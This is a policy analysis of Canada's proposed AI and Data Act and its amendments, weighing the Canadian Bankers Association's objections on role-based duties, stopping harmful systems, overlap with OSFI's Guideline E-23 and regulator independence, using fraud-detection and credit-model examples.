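Under the 2022 bill, anyone who designed, developed, supplied or managed an AI system was "responsible" for it. The model developer, the vendor and the bank would all have had to assess and mitigate the fraud system's risks. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's guide, developers feared liability for what happened after they handed a system over, so the amendments gave each role its own duties.

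| Party in the example | Role | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Supplies a machine learning model (section 9) | Measures on data and biased output; a "model card" with information set by regulation |
| Vendor | Supplies a high-impact system (section 10) | Impact assessment, mitigation measures, tests, features for human oversight, reliability, a manual |
| Bank | Changes the system (section 10.2) | None stated, but the result may count as a new system |
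| Bank | Manages its operations (section 11) | Its own mitigation measures and tests, human oversight, user feedback, a public description, stopping after serious harm |

The association wanted an "unambiguous mapping" of these roles to what companies do, and singled out the modifier's role as unclear. Its concern was reasonable, because section 10.2 did not specify who had to assess a system after it was changed. The section treated a changed system as a distinct one if the change could create different risks, make the vendor's mitigation measures less effective or move the system into another class of use. Lowering the blocking score probably qualifies, because the vendor tested its safeguards at the old score. But section 10 applied to whoever made a system available, and the bank was not supplying its version to anyone.

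ISED wrote in its guide that responsibility would fall on "the party in control of those changes", which means the bank. The amendments also make the bank responsible, but less directly. Under section 11(1)(a), an operator with reasonable grounds to believe that nobody had completed the section 10 steps had to ensure that they were completed. A bank that has just modified a system knows that nobody has assessed the new version. One sentence in section 10.2 would have made the bank's responsibility clear.

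It is harder to determine how large a change had to be. According to the guide, the rule applied to changes "so substantial" that they altered how a system would meet its obligations. The section had no such qualifier and covered changes that "could" make safeguards less effective. Fraud teams have to retrain their models because criminals change their methods. If every monthly update created a distinct system, a bank would need twelve impact assessments and twelve manuals a year. The association had asked for the word "materially" in the CPPA's definition of automated decision systems, and the same word would have helped here.

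The association was more worried about duties to ensure that other companies had met their obligations. It argued that these duties could discourage Canadian companies from buying AI systems and make it harder for vendors to sell them. It also objected to giving companies duties they lacked the control to carry out.

This duty was narrower for the bank than the association's description suggests. Section 11(1)(a) applied only if there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had not taken a required step, so the bank did not have to audit every vendor. Section 10(1)(f) was stricter for the vendor, which had to ensure that the model developer's measures and model card were in place whether or not it suspected a problem.

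Once the bank had grounds for suspicion, however, the duty could be impossible to meet. If the vendor had never supplied a manual and refused to show any test results, the bank would still have to make sure that the tests had happened and keep records of the system's data and processes, which only the vendor had. A large bank could insist on access in the contract, but a small one might have to give up the product. The condition also gave banks a reason not to question their vendors, because a bank that asked nothing would find fewer grounds for suspicion.

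The amendments already contained a possible solution. Section 7(1)(i) required a qualified third party to assess a general-purpose system's compliance before the system went on the market. Section 10 had no equivalent for high-impact systems. An independent assessment that buyers could rely on would have cost vendors money but spared each bank from investigating the same product. The association asked for the dependencies between companies to be "clarified and minimized" but did not propose such an assessment.

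### When the bank had to stop the system

Under the amendments, an operator that suspected serious harm or ineffective safeguards had to carry out an assessment (section 11(1)(g) for high-impact systems and section 8.2(1)(e) for general-purpose ones). The operator had to stop the system only if the assessment confirmed that the system's use had caused serious harm, or that the mitigation measures did not work against such harm. The association left out the assessment when it described this as an obligation to cease operations on reasonable grounds to suspect serious harm or ineffective safeguards. The operator could restart the system once it had put better measures in place, and it had to send the Commissioner a report and give notice when the system resumed.

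Suppose that after the retraining, the fraud system starts blocking most card payments by people who have recently moved to Canada. One of them cannot buy medicine and ends up in hospital. When the bank hears of this, it has to investigate and, if it confirms the cause, stop the system. If a pharmacist had handed over the medicine on credit, the bank might still have had to stop the system, because ISED's guide included "near misses", cases in which only luck or outside intervention prevented serious harm. The amendments set no deadline for the investigation, so a slow one could have left the system running for weeks.

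The association asked the government to clarify "serious harm". ISED's guide gave death and bodily harm as examples, but the Act's definition of harm also included economic loss. A bank could not tell from the amendments whether an eviction caused by a blocked rent payment would be serious. The CPPA did define "significant harm" for reporting data breaches, and its list included bodily harm, loss of employment, financial loss and damage to a credit record. AIDA would have needed a higher threshold, since a bank should not have to shut down a fraud system over a $20 loss, but a similar list with a test of severity was feasible.

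Shutting down a fraud-detection system could be costly. Suppose a bank handles a million card payments a day, of which 500 are fraudulent and worth $400 on average. The system blocks 2,000 payments a day, 400 of them fraudulent, so it prevents $160,000 of fraud and wrongly stops 1,600 honest payments. A ten-day shutdown would let through another $1.6 million of fraud, and more if criminals noticed, but it would also spare customers 16,000 wrongly blocked payments.

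The bank might have avoided most of this cost if the retrained version counted as a distinct system, because it could then have stopped that version and gone back to the vendor's original. This would not have worked if the original had the same fault.

For such cases, the association wanted an exception for systems that "perform a critical function", such as one related to public safety, security, or critical "organizational, industry or public infrastructure". The concern is legitimate because the amendments did not let an operator weigh the harm from stopping a system against the harm from continuing to run it. But almost any important system in a bank, including the one that approves loans, is critical to the organization. Civil-liberties groups were already unhappy with the bill's exemptions. Tim McSorley of the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group criticized its "unacceptably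 broad exceptions" for national security, according to Law360. He was not discussing banks, but the association's list also set no limits on "security".

Another problem is that the exception would have applied only after the bank had confirmed that its system had seriously harmed someone or that its safeguards did not work. Under a broad exception, the bank could have kept blocking the newcomers' cards, with no deadline for fixing the fault. The association proposed no conditions, such as a time limit or extra protection for the people affected.

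A narrower exception could have let the bank continue only if stopping would probably cause more serious harm, and only while staff reviewed every block on the affected customers' cards. The minister could still have ordered a shutdown if there was a risk of imminent and serious harm. AI Governance and Safety Canada, a non-profit group, called this power "an essential tool" for protecting Canadians. But the minister would often have depended on the bank's report to learn of a problem, so the exception should also have kept the duty to report.

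## Overlap with other rules, and who should enforce the law

A bank that used software to approve credit cards already answered to several authorities. OSFI supervised how it managed its models, the Financial Consumer Agency of Canada enforced the consumer rules in banking law, and privacy and human rights law also applied. The association did not want AIDA to repeat what these rules already required.

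The Canadian Bankers Association first made this argument briefly, in its *Submission to Standing Committee on Industry and Technology* (2024). The submission mentions OSFI only once, as an example of a domestic regulator with which the government should coordinate. The association did not mention Guideline E-23 or ask for an exemption based on it. It asked the government to avoid overlap between AIDA and the CPPA, for instance on transparency, the data used to develop AI systems and thresholds of harm, and between AIDA and other laws, "such as human rights laws and sector specific laws". It also asked for exemptions from the accountability framework in section 12 where this would overlap or conflict with "existing regulatory expectations". For a bank, that phrase most naturally means OSFI's guidelines, which OSFI describes as expectations.

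### Duplication, conflict and gaps

Rules can overlap in several ways. Two rules duplicate each other if a bank has to do the same work twice. This wastes money, but lawmakers can fix it by letting one piece of work count under both rules. Rules conflict if a bank cannot obey both, and then one of them has to change. Two laws can also cover the same software because one fills a gap in the other, and an exemption would reopen that gap.

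Section 6 of the 2022 bill, the rule on anonymized data, clearly duplicated the CPPA, which had its own standard. A bank that stripped names from old loan files to train a credit model would have had to satisfy both. The November 2023 amendments removed the rule from AIDA, with the association's support. This removed little protection, because the amendments still required measures on the data behind models for high-impact systems.

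A true conflict is harder to find, and the association did not give an example. Bias testing comes closest. To check whether a credit model treats ethnic groups differently, a bank has to know or estimate its applicants' ethnicity, but privacy law discourages it from collecting more personal information than it needs. A bank could probably do the testing with consent or statistical estimates, but guidance from both regulators would have helped.

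### What OSFI required in January 2024

When the association wrote its brief, the guideline in force was OSFI's *Enterprise-Wide Model Risk Management for Deposit-Taking Institutions* (2017). It covered "credit adjudication and scoring models", but its full requirements applied only to banks that OSFI had approved to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Those banks had to have independent reviewers vet a model before use and had to review their riskiest models at least once a year. Other banks had to give OSFI an inventory of their models, identify the riskiest ones and meet some requirements related to capital. OSFI asked them only to "strive" to comply with the rest, so a small bank might have had to do little more with its credit-scoring model than list it in the inventory.

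OSFI had published a draft replacement on November 20, 2023, eight days before the minister sent his AIDA amendments to the committee. According to *Modernizing Financial Risk Management*, a summary of the draft by the law firm Blakes, OSFI planned for the new version to take effect in July 2025. In the covering letter to *Guideline E-23*, Amar Munipalle, an OSFI executive director, reported that financial institutions had objected that twelve months was too little time to prepare and had asked for three years. OSFI issued the final text in September 2025, effective May 1, 2027. That gave banks about twenty months, somewhat less than the two years the association had wanted for AIDA. In July 2026, Friesen wrote in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how* that banks and insurers had less than a year to show regulators how their AI makes decisions.

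The "existing" expectations of January 2024 were therefore much less extensive than the current ones, especially for small banks. The association's case was stronger if Parliament took the draft into account, but the draft was not final and later changed.

The final version of OSFI's *Guideline E-23* covers all models at all federally regulated financial institutions. Its definition of a model includes methods based on judgment, so it probably covers even the simple spreadsheet with the 40% debt limit, which the amended AIDA probably did not. When institutions complained that the definition was too broad, OSFI deliberately kept it broad. But each institution decides which of its models carry more than negligible risk, and only those need the full set of controls. This is close to the risk threshold the association wanted in AIDA.

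### A lending model under both sets of rules

Suppose a bank uses a machine learning model to approve or refuse credit-card applications. The table compares the final guideline with the duties the amended AIDA would have placed on the bank as the model's operator.

| Subject | Guideline E-23, from May 2027 | AIDA with the November 2023 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Adverse financial impact on the bank, including through its reputation | Harm to individuals and biased output |
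| Checks | Risk rating, independent review, internal approval | Measures to reduce risks, and tests of those measures |
| Bias | Understand and manage bias in data; consider biased outcomes | Identify, assess and mitigate risks of biased output |
| Human oversight | Depends on the model and its risk | Always required |
| Paperwork | Inventory, documentation, defined roles | Records, written accountability framework |
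| Information for outsiders | No public description | Public description; a way for users to give feedback |
| When the model fails | Contingency plans, escalation within the bank, possibly retiring the model | Stop the system after confirmed serious harm and report to the Commissioner |
| Legal force | A supervisor's expectation | A statutory duty, with fines |

The two sets of rules duplicate each other most in the paperwork they require. Section 12 required a written framework with policies on risk and data, a description of staff training, and procedures for employees to report serious harm. The framework also had to describe the roles and reporting structure of "all personnel" who helped to manage the system. The association doubted that this last requirement was worth the effort. Guideline E-23 already calls for a bank to define the responsibilities of a model's owners, developers,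 reviewers, approvers and users.

One document could probably have met both requirements. Read literally, "all personnel" might include call-centre employees who explain refusals to customers, but a description of job categories would probably have been enough. Section 12(6), which the association supported, also required companies to consider their size and the risks of the system. However, regulations could have prescribed a different format, forcing the bank to rewrite the same policies for a second reader.

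The association wanted to settle the exemptions during consultations on the regulations. This was risky for banks because the statute itself imposed the duty to have a framework, and the amendments gave cabinet no obvious power to excuse a company from it. Asking for an exemption in section 12 would have been safer.

The guideline is stricter than AIDA on some points. It requires reviewers to be independent of the model's developers, whereas AIDA did not require independent testing of a high-impact system unless the Commissioner had grounds for an audit. The guideline also expects banks to watch for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as borrowers or the economy change. But it does not require the bank to tell the public anything about the credit-card model, or to stop using the model because it has seriously harmed someone.

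### The bank's risk and the applicant's risk

The main objection to relying on OSFI is that it protects the soundness of banks, while AIDA was meant to protect individuals. These aims often coincide, since a model that misjudges borrowers is bad for both. But suppose the credit-card model refuses 500 creditworthy applicants a year from one ethnic group, each of whom would have earned the bank $150 in profit. The bank loses $75,000, which is negligible for a bank with $20 billion in revenue, but the applicants may have to borrow at much higher rates elsewhere or go without credit.

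In its final guideline, OSFI considers effects on these applicants as well as on capital. It includes "customer impacts" among the factors in a model's risk rating, and asks the owners of AI models to consider biased outcomes, social and ethical implications, and privacy. OSFI's *Backgrounder* to the guideline also lists consumer protection among the things that model risk can affect.

However, the guideline defines model risk as the risk of adverse financial impact, and it links unfair outputs to "associated reputational risks". Unfairness damages a bank's reputation only if someone outside the bank discovers it, and the guideline does not require the bank to publish its bias tests. Undiscovered unfairness may therefore continue to cause harm while posing little risk to the bank.

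Besides OSFI's oversight, the Canadian Human Rights Act already prohibits banks from discriminating against customers. The consumer agency also published a joint report with OSFI in September 2024 on the uses and risks of AI, based partly on a questionnaire to financial institutions, according to Fasken's *Navigating Artificial Intelligence Risks for Financial Institutions* (2024). But human rights law relies heavily on complaints, and people rarely complain about discrimination they cannot see. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada made this argument for AIDA in its guide to the amendments, warning of "pervasive but hidden effects" on historically marginalized groups.

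Guideline E-23 was therefore a good reason to spare banks a second set of governance documents, but not to exempt them from AIDA's duties on bias, publication and serious harm.

### Why medical devices had an exclusion and banks did not

The government's answer to the complaint about overlap was section 36.1(2)(d) of the amendments, which required cabinet to consider existing regulation before changing the list of high-impact uses. ISED also left medical devices out of the health-care class from the start, because Health Canada assesses them before they go on sale and monitors them afterwards.

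ISED did not explain in its guide why banks had no similar exclusion, but there are good reasons for the difference. Health Canada checks whether a device is safe for the patient, the same person AIDA would have protected. OSFI supervises the lender rather than protecting the borrower, and under Guideline E-23 the bank, not OSFI, approves each credit-card model before using it.

An exclusion for lending would also have been too broad. The schedule listed uses, not types of company, so removing credit decisions from it would have exempted every lender's credit decisions from AIDA. Many lenders, including online lenders and most credit unions, are outside OSFI's supervision and would not have had to follow Guideline E-23 either. Limiting the exclusion to federally regulated institutions would have avoided this, but competitors could have complained that the rules for the same model depended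 on who owned it.

Section 36.1(2)(d) gave banks less than it seemed to. It applied only when cabinet changed the list, and even then cabinet only had to consider existing regulation as one factor among several. ISED compared it to section 93(4) of the Canadian Environmental Protection Act, but that section forbids cabinet to regulate an aspect of a toxic substance if it believes that another federal law already provides sufficient protection. The AIDA provision also referred to regulation under an "Act", so banks would have had to argue that an OSFI guideline counted.

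### The European shortcut for banks

The EU's AI Act applies to banks but lets them meet some of its requirements through their existing governance. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for complying with the Act. A financial institution fulfils most of this duty by following the internal governance rules in EU financial law. Following those rules does not fulfil the requirements for risk management, monitoring after the system goes on the market, or reporting serious incidents. Under Article 26, a bank that uses a high-risk system can similarly fulfil its duty to monitor the system by following the financial governance rules. The bank's financial supervisor normally enforces the Act when the system is directly connected to financial services.

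ISED noted in its guide that the European law required a quality management system comparable to the section 12 framework. ISED brought that duty into AIDA but left out the European shortcut for financial institutions. A Canadian version of the shortcut could have let a bank's documents under Guideline E-23 satisfy the parts of section 12 on roles, risk and data, while keeping the duties on bias and serious harm. This would have answered the association's best argument with little loss of protection for applicants.

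The amendments gave OSFI a much smaller role than European supervisors have. The Commissioner could make arrangements to assist OSFI and the consumer agency, but could not let them enforce AIDA against banks. OSFI could send the Commissioner information about a bank, despite any other federal law. That might have saved the bank from producing the same file twice, but it might also have made banks less frank with OSFI if they expected it to pass their admissions about a weak model to the Commissioner, who could investigate them for an offence.

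### An independent Commissioner

The association also objected that the same office would probably be responsible for both AIDA policy and enforcement, since the AI and Data Commissioner would still work inside ISED. Officials might then enforce what they had wanted the law to achieve rather than interpret its text impartially.

The Canadian Labour Congress also wanted an independent Commissioner, but because it feared that ISED would be too lenient with companies, whereas the association worried that companies could not predict what ISED would do. Siobhán Vipond told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that a department responsible for promoting the AI industry should not house the office that supervises it. Jim Balsillie listed the lack of an "independent and expert regulator" among the Act's flaws. The change is probably sensible, since groups with such different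 interests asked for it.

The government did include some protection. If the minister asked for an audit without reasonable grounds, the Commissioner had to refuse and explain why in writing. The Commissioner also had to publish an annual enforcement report. ISED wrote in its guide that it intended the Commissioner to carry out key functions independently.

But the minister would have kept the power to order companies to fix or stop their systems. The minister would also have exercised the Commissioner's powers if no Commissioner was in place, so a government could have undone the separation by leaving the post empty. The Privacy Commissioner, who would have enforced the CPPA, reports to Parliament and does not depend on a minister in this way. The association did not say which model of independence it preferred.

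### A tribunal and rules of procedure

The association also complained that AIDA had no tribunal like the one in the privacy part of Bill C-27, no rules on evidence or on how to start and conduct proceedings, and no mandate for settling disputes informally. It linked these omissions to the size of the penalties.

AIDA had less need for a tribunal than the CPPA did. Its largest fines, including the 3% of global revenue for breaching the ordinary duties, were for offences, so a prosecutor would have had to prove the case in a criminal court, which already has rules of evidence. The CPPA needed a tribunal partly because the Privacy Commissioner could recommend an administrative penalty of up to 3% of revenue, and someone had to decide, without a criminal trial, whether to impose it.

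The association had a stronger case on AIDA's own administrative penalties and the minister's orders. The bill left the design of those penalties to regulation. An order to shut down a fraud-detection system could cost a bank more than many fines. The bank could have asked the Federal Court to review the order, but courts usually consider whether such a decision was reasonable, not whether it was the best one. A tribunal with technical expertise could have re-examined the evidence.

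A tribunal also has drawbacks. It gives large companies another chance to delay a decision, and people harmed by a system usually have less money for a long dispute. If a bank could keep its system running during an appeal, a tribunal would also have weakened the minister's power to stop imminent harm. The association did not ask for a short appeal deadline or a rule keeping urgent orders in force during appeals, which together would have solved most of these problems.

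### The argument after the bill died

The Canadian Bankers Association made its case about OSFI much more explicit after Bill C-27 died. In March 2025 it replied to the Canadian Securities Administrators, the umbrella group of provincial and territorial securities regulators, which had asked whether AI in capital markets needed new rules. In its reply, *CSA Consultation* (2025), the association asked the regulators to avoid overlap with "existing OSFI guidance" and named three guidelines: the draft of E-23, one on third-party risk, and one on technology and cyber risk. It considered the current rules sufficient, even for AI systems that are hard to explain.

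In the letter, the association also proposed a more precise remedy than in the brief. If the regulators decided that smaller independent dealers needed new rules, it wanted "substituted compliance exemptions" for dealers within large institutions that already follow OSFI's guidelines. Substituted compliance means that following one regulator's rules counts as following another's, as in the European shortcut. This is reasonable when rules truly duplicate each other, but securities rules protect investors, so the regulators would have had to check that OSFI's guidelines protected them equally well. A blanket exemption would also have given bank-owned dealers a cost advantage over independent ones.

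The Canadian Bankers Association's *CBA's Submission to the Federal Government’s Consultation on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy* also criticizes existing regulators, blaming slow adoption of AI partly on "overlapping expectations across prudential, conduct, and privacy regulators". For banks, these would include OSFI, the consumer agency and the Privacy Commissioner. The submission asks these regulators to use words such as "fairness" and "explainability" consistently. This is a useful request, because a bank can follow three sets of principles more easily if they share definitions.

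In the same submission, the association argues that banks cannot properly assess AI risks unless vendors must disclose where their data came from and how they govern their models. OSFI cannot easily fill this gap because it supervises banks, not software companies. When institutions asked what to do about vendors that refuse to share documentation, Munipalle replied that each institution had to make sure it got what it needed. AIDA would have helped by requiring developers to pass on a "model card" and suppliers to pass on a manual. Yet in the 2025 letter the association had argued that vendors without direct contact with clients should remain subject to commercial contracts rather than direct regulation. These positions seem inconsistent, unless capital markets are a special case.

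### OSFI considers a safety code

OSFI itself has become less confident that its existing guidance is enough. In April 2026 it emailed banks' technology chiefs to warn them about Claude Mythos, a powerful AI model from the American company Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). On October 7, the superintendent, Peter Routledge, said that OSFI was considering an AI "safety code" for financial institutions. *Canada’s banking regulator weighs new rules for AI risks* (Chouiekh, 2026) reported that OSFI had moved from a largely hands-off approach to considering minimum standards. Routledge pointed to models that could help with cyberattacks and to AI agents that work with little human oversight.

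The next day OSFI (2026) released a risk update on frontier AI, the most advanced models. The update focused on how these models can amplify cyber, technology, third-party and reputational risks, according to The Canadian Press' *OSFI says geopolitical, economic and AI risks have intensified for financial system* (2026). These are mostly risks to institutions and the financial system. Unless the code goes further, it will do little for an applicant who is turned down because of a biased model.

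The government's new Bill C-36 is devoted to privacy, so OSFI may set AI standards for banks before Parliament does. An OSFI code would suit the association better than AIDA in one respect, because it would not give banks another regulator to deal with. But it could duplicate Guideline E-23, and its minimum standards may be more prescriptive than the principles the association prefers. OSFI had no draft in October and had not formally approved a timeline. Routledge thought consultation could begin as early as spring 2027, so banks might be commenting on the code just as Guideline E-23 takes effect.
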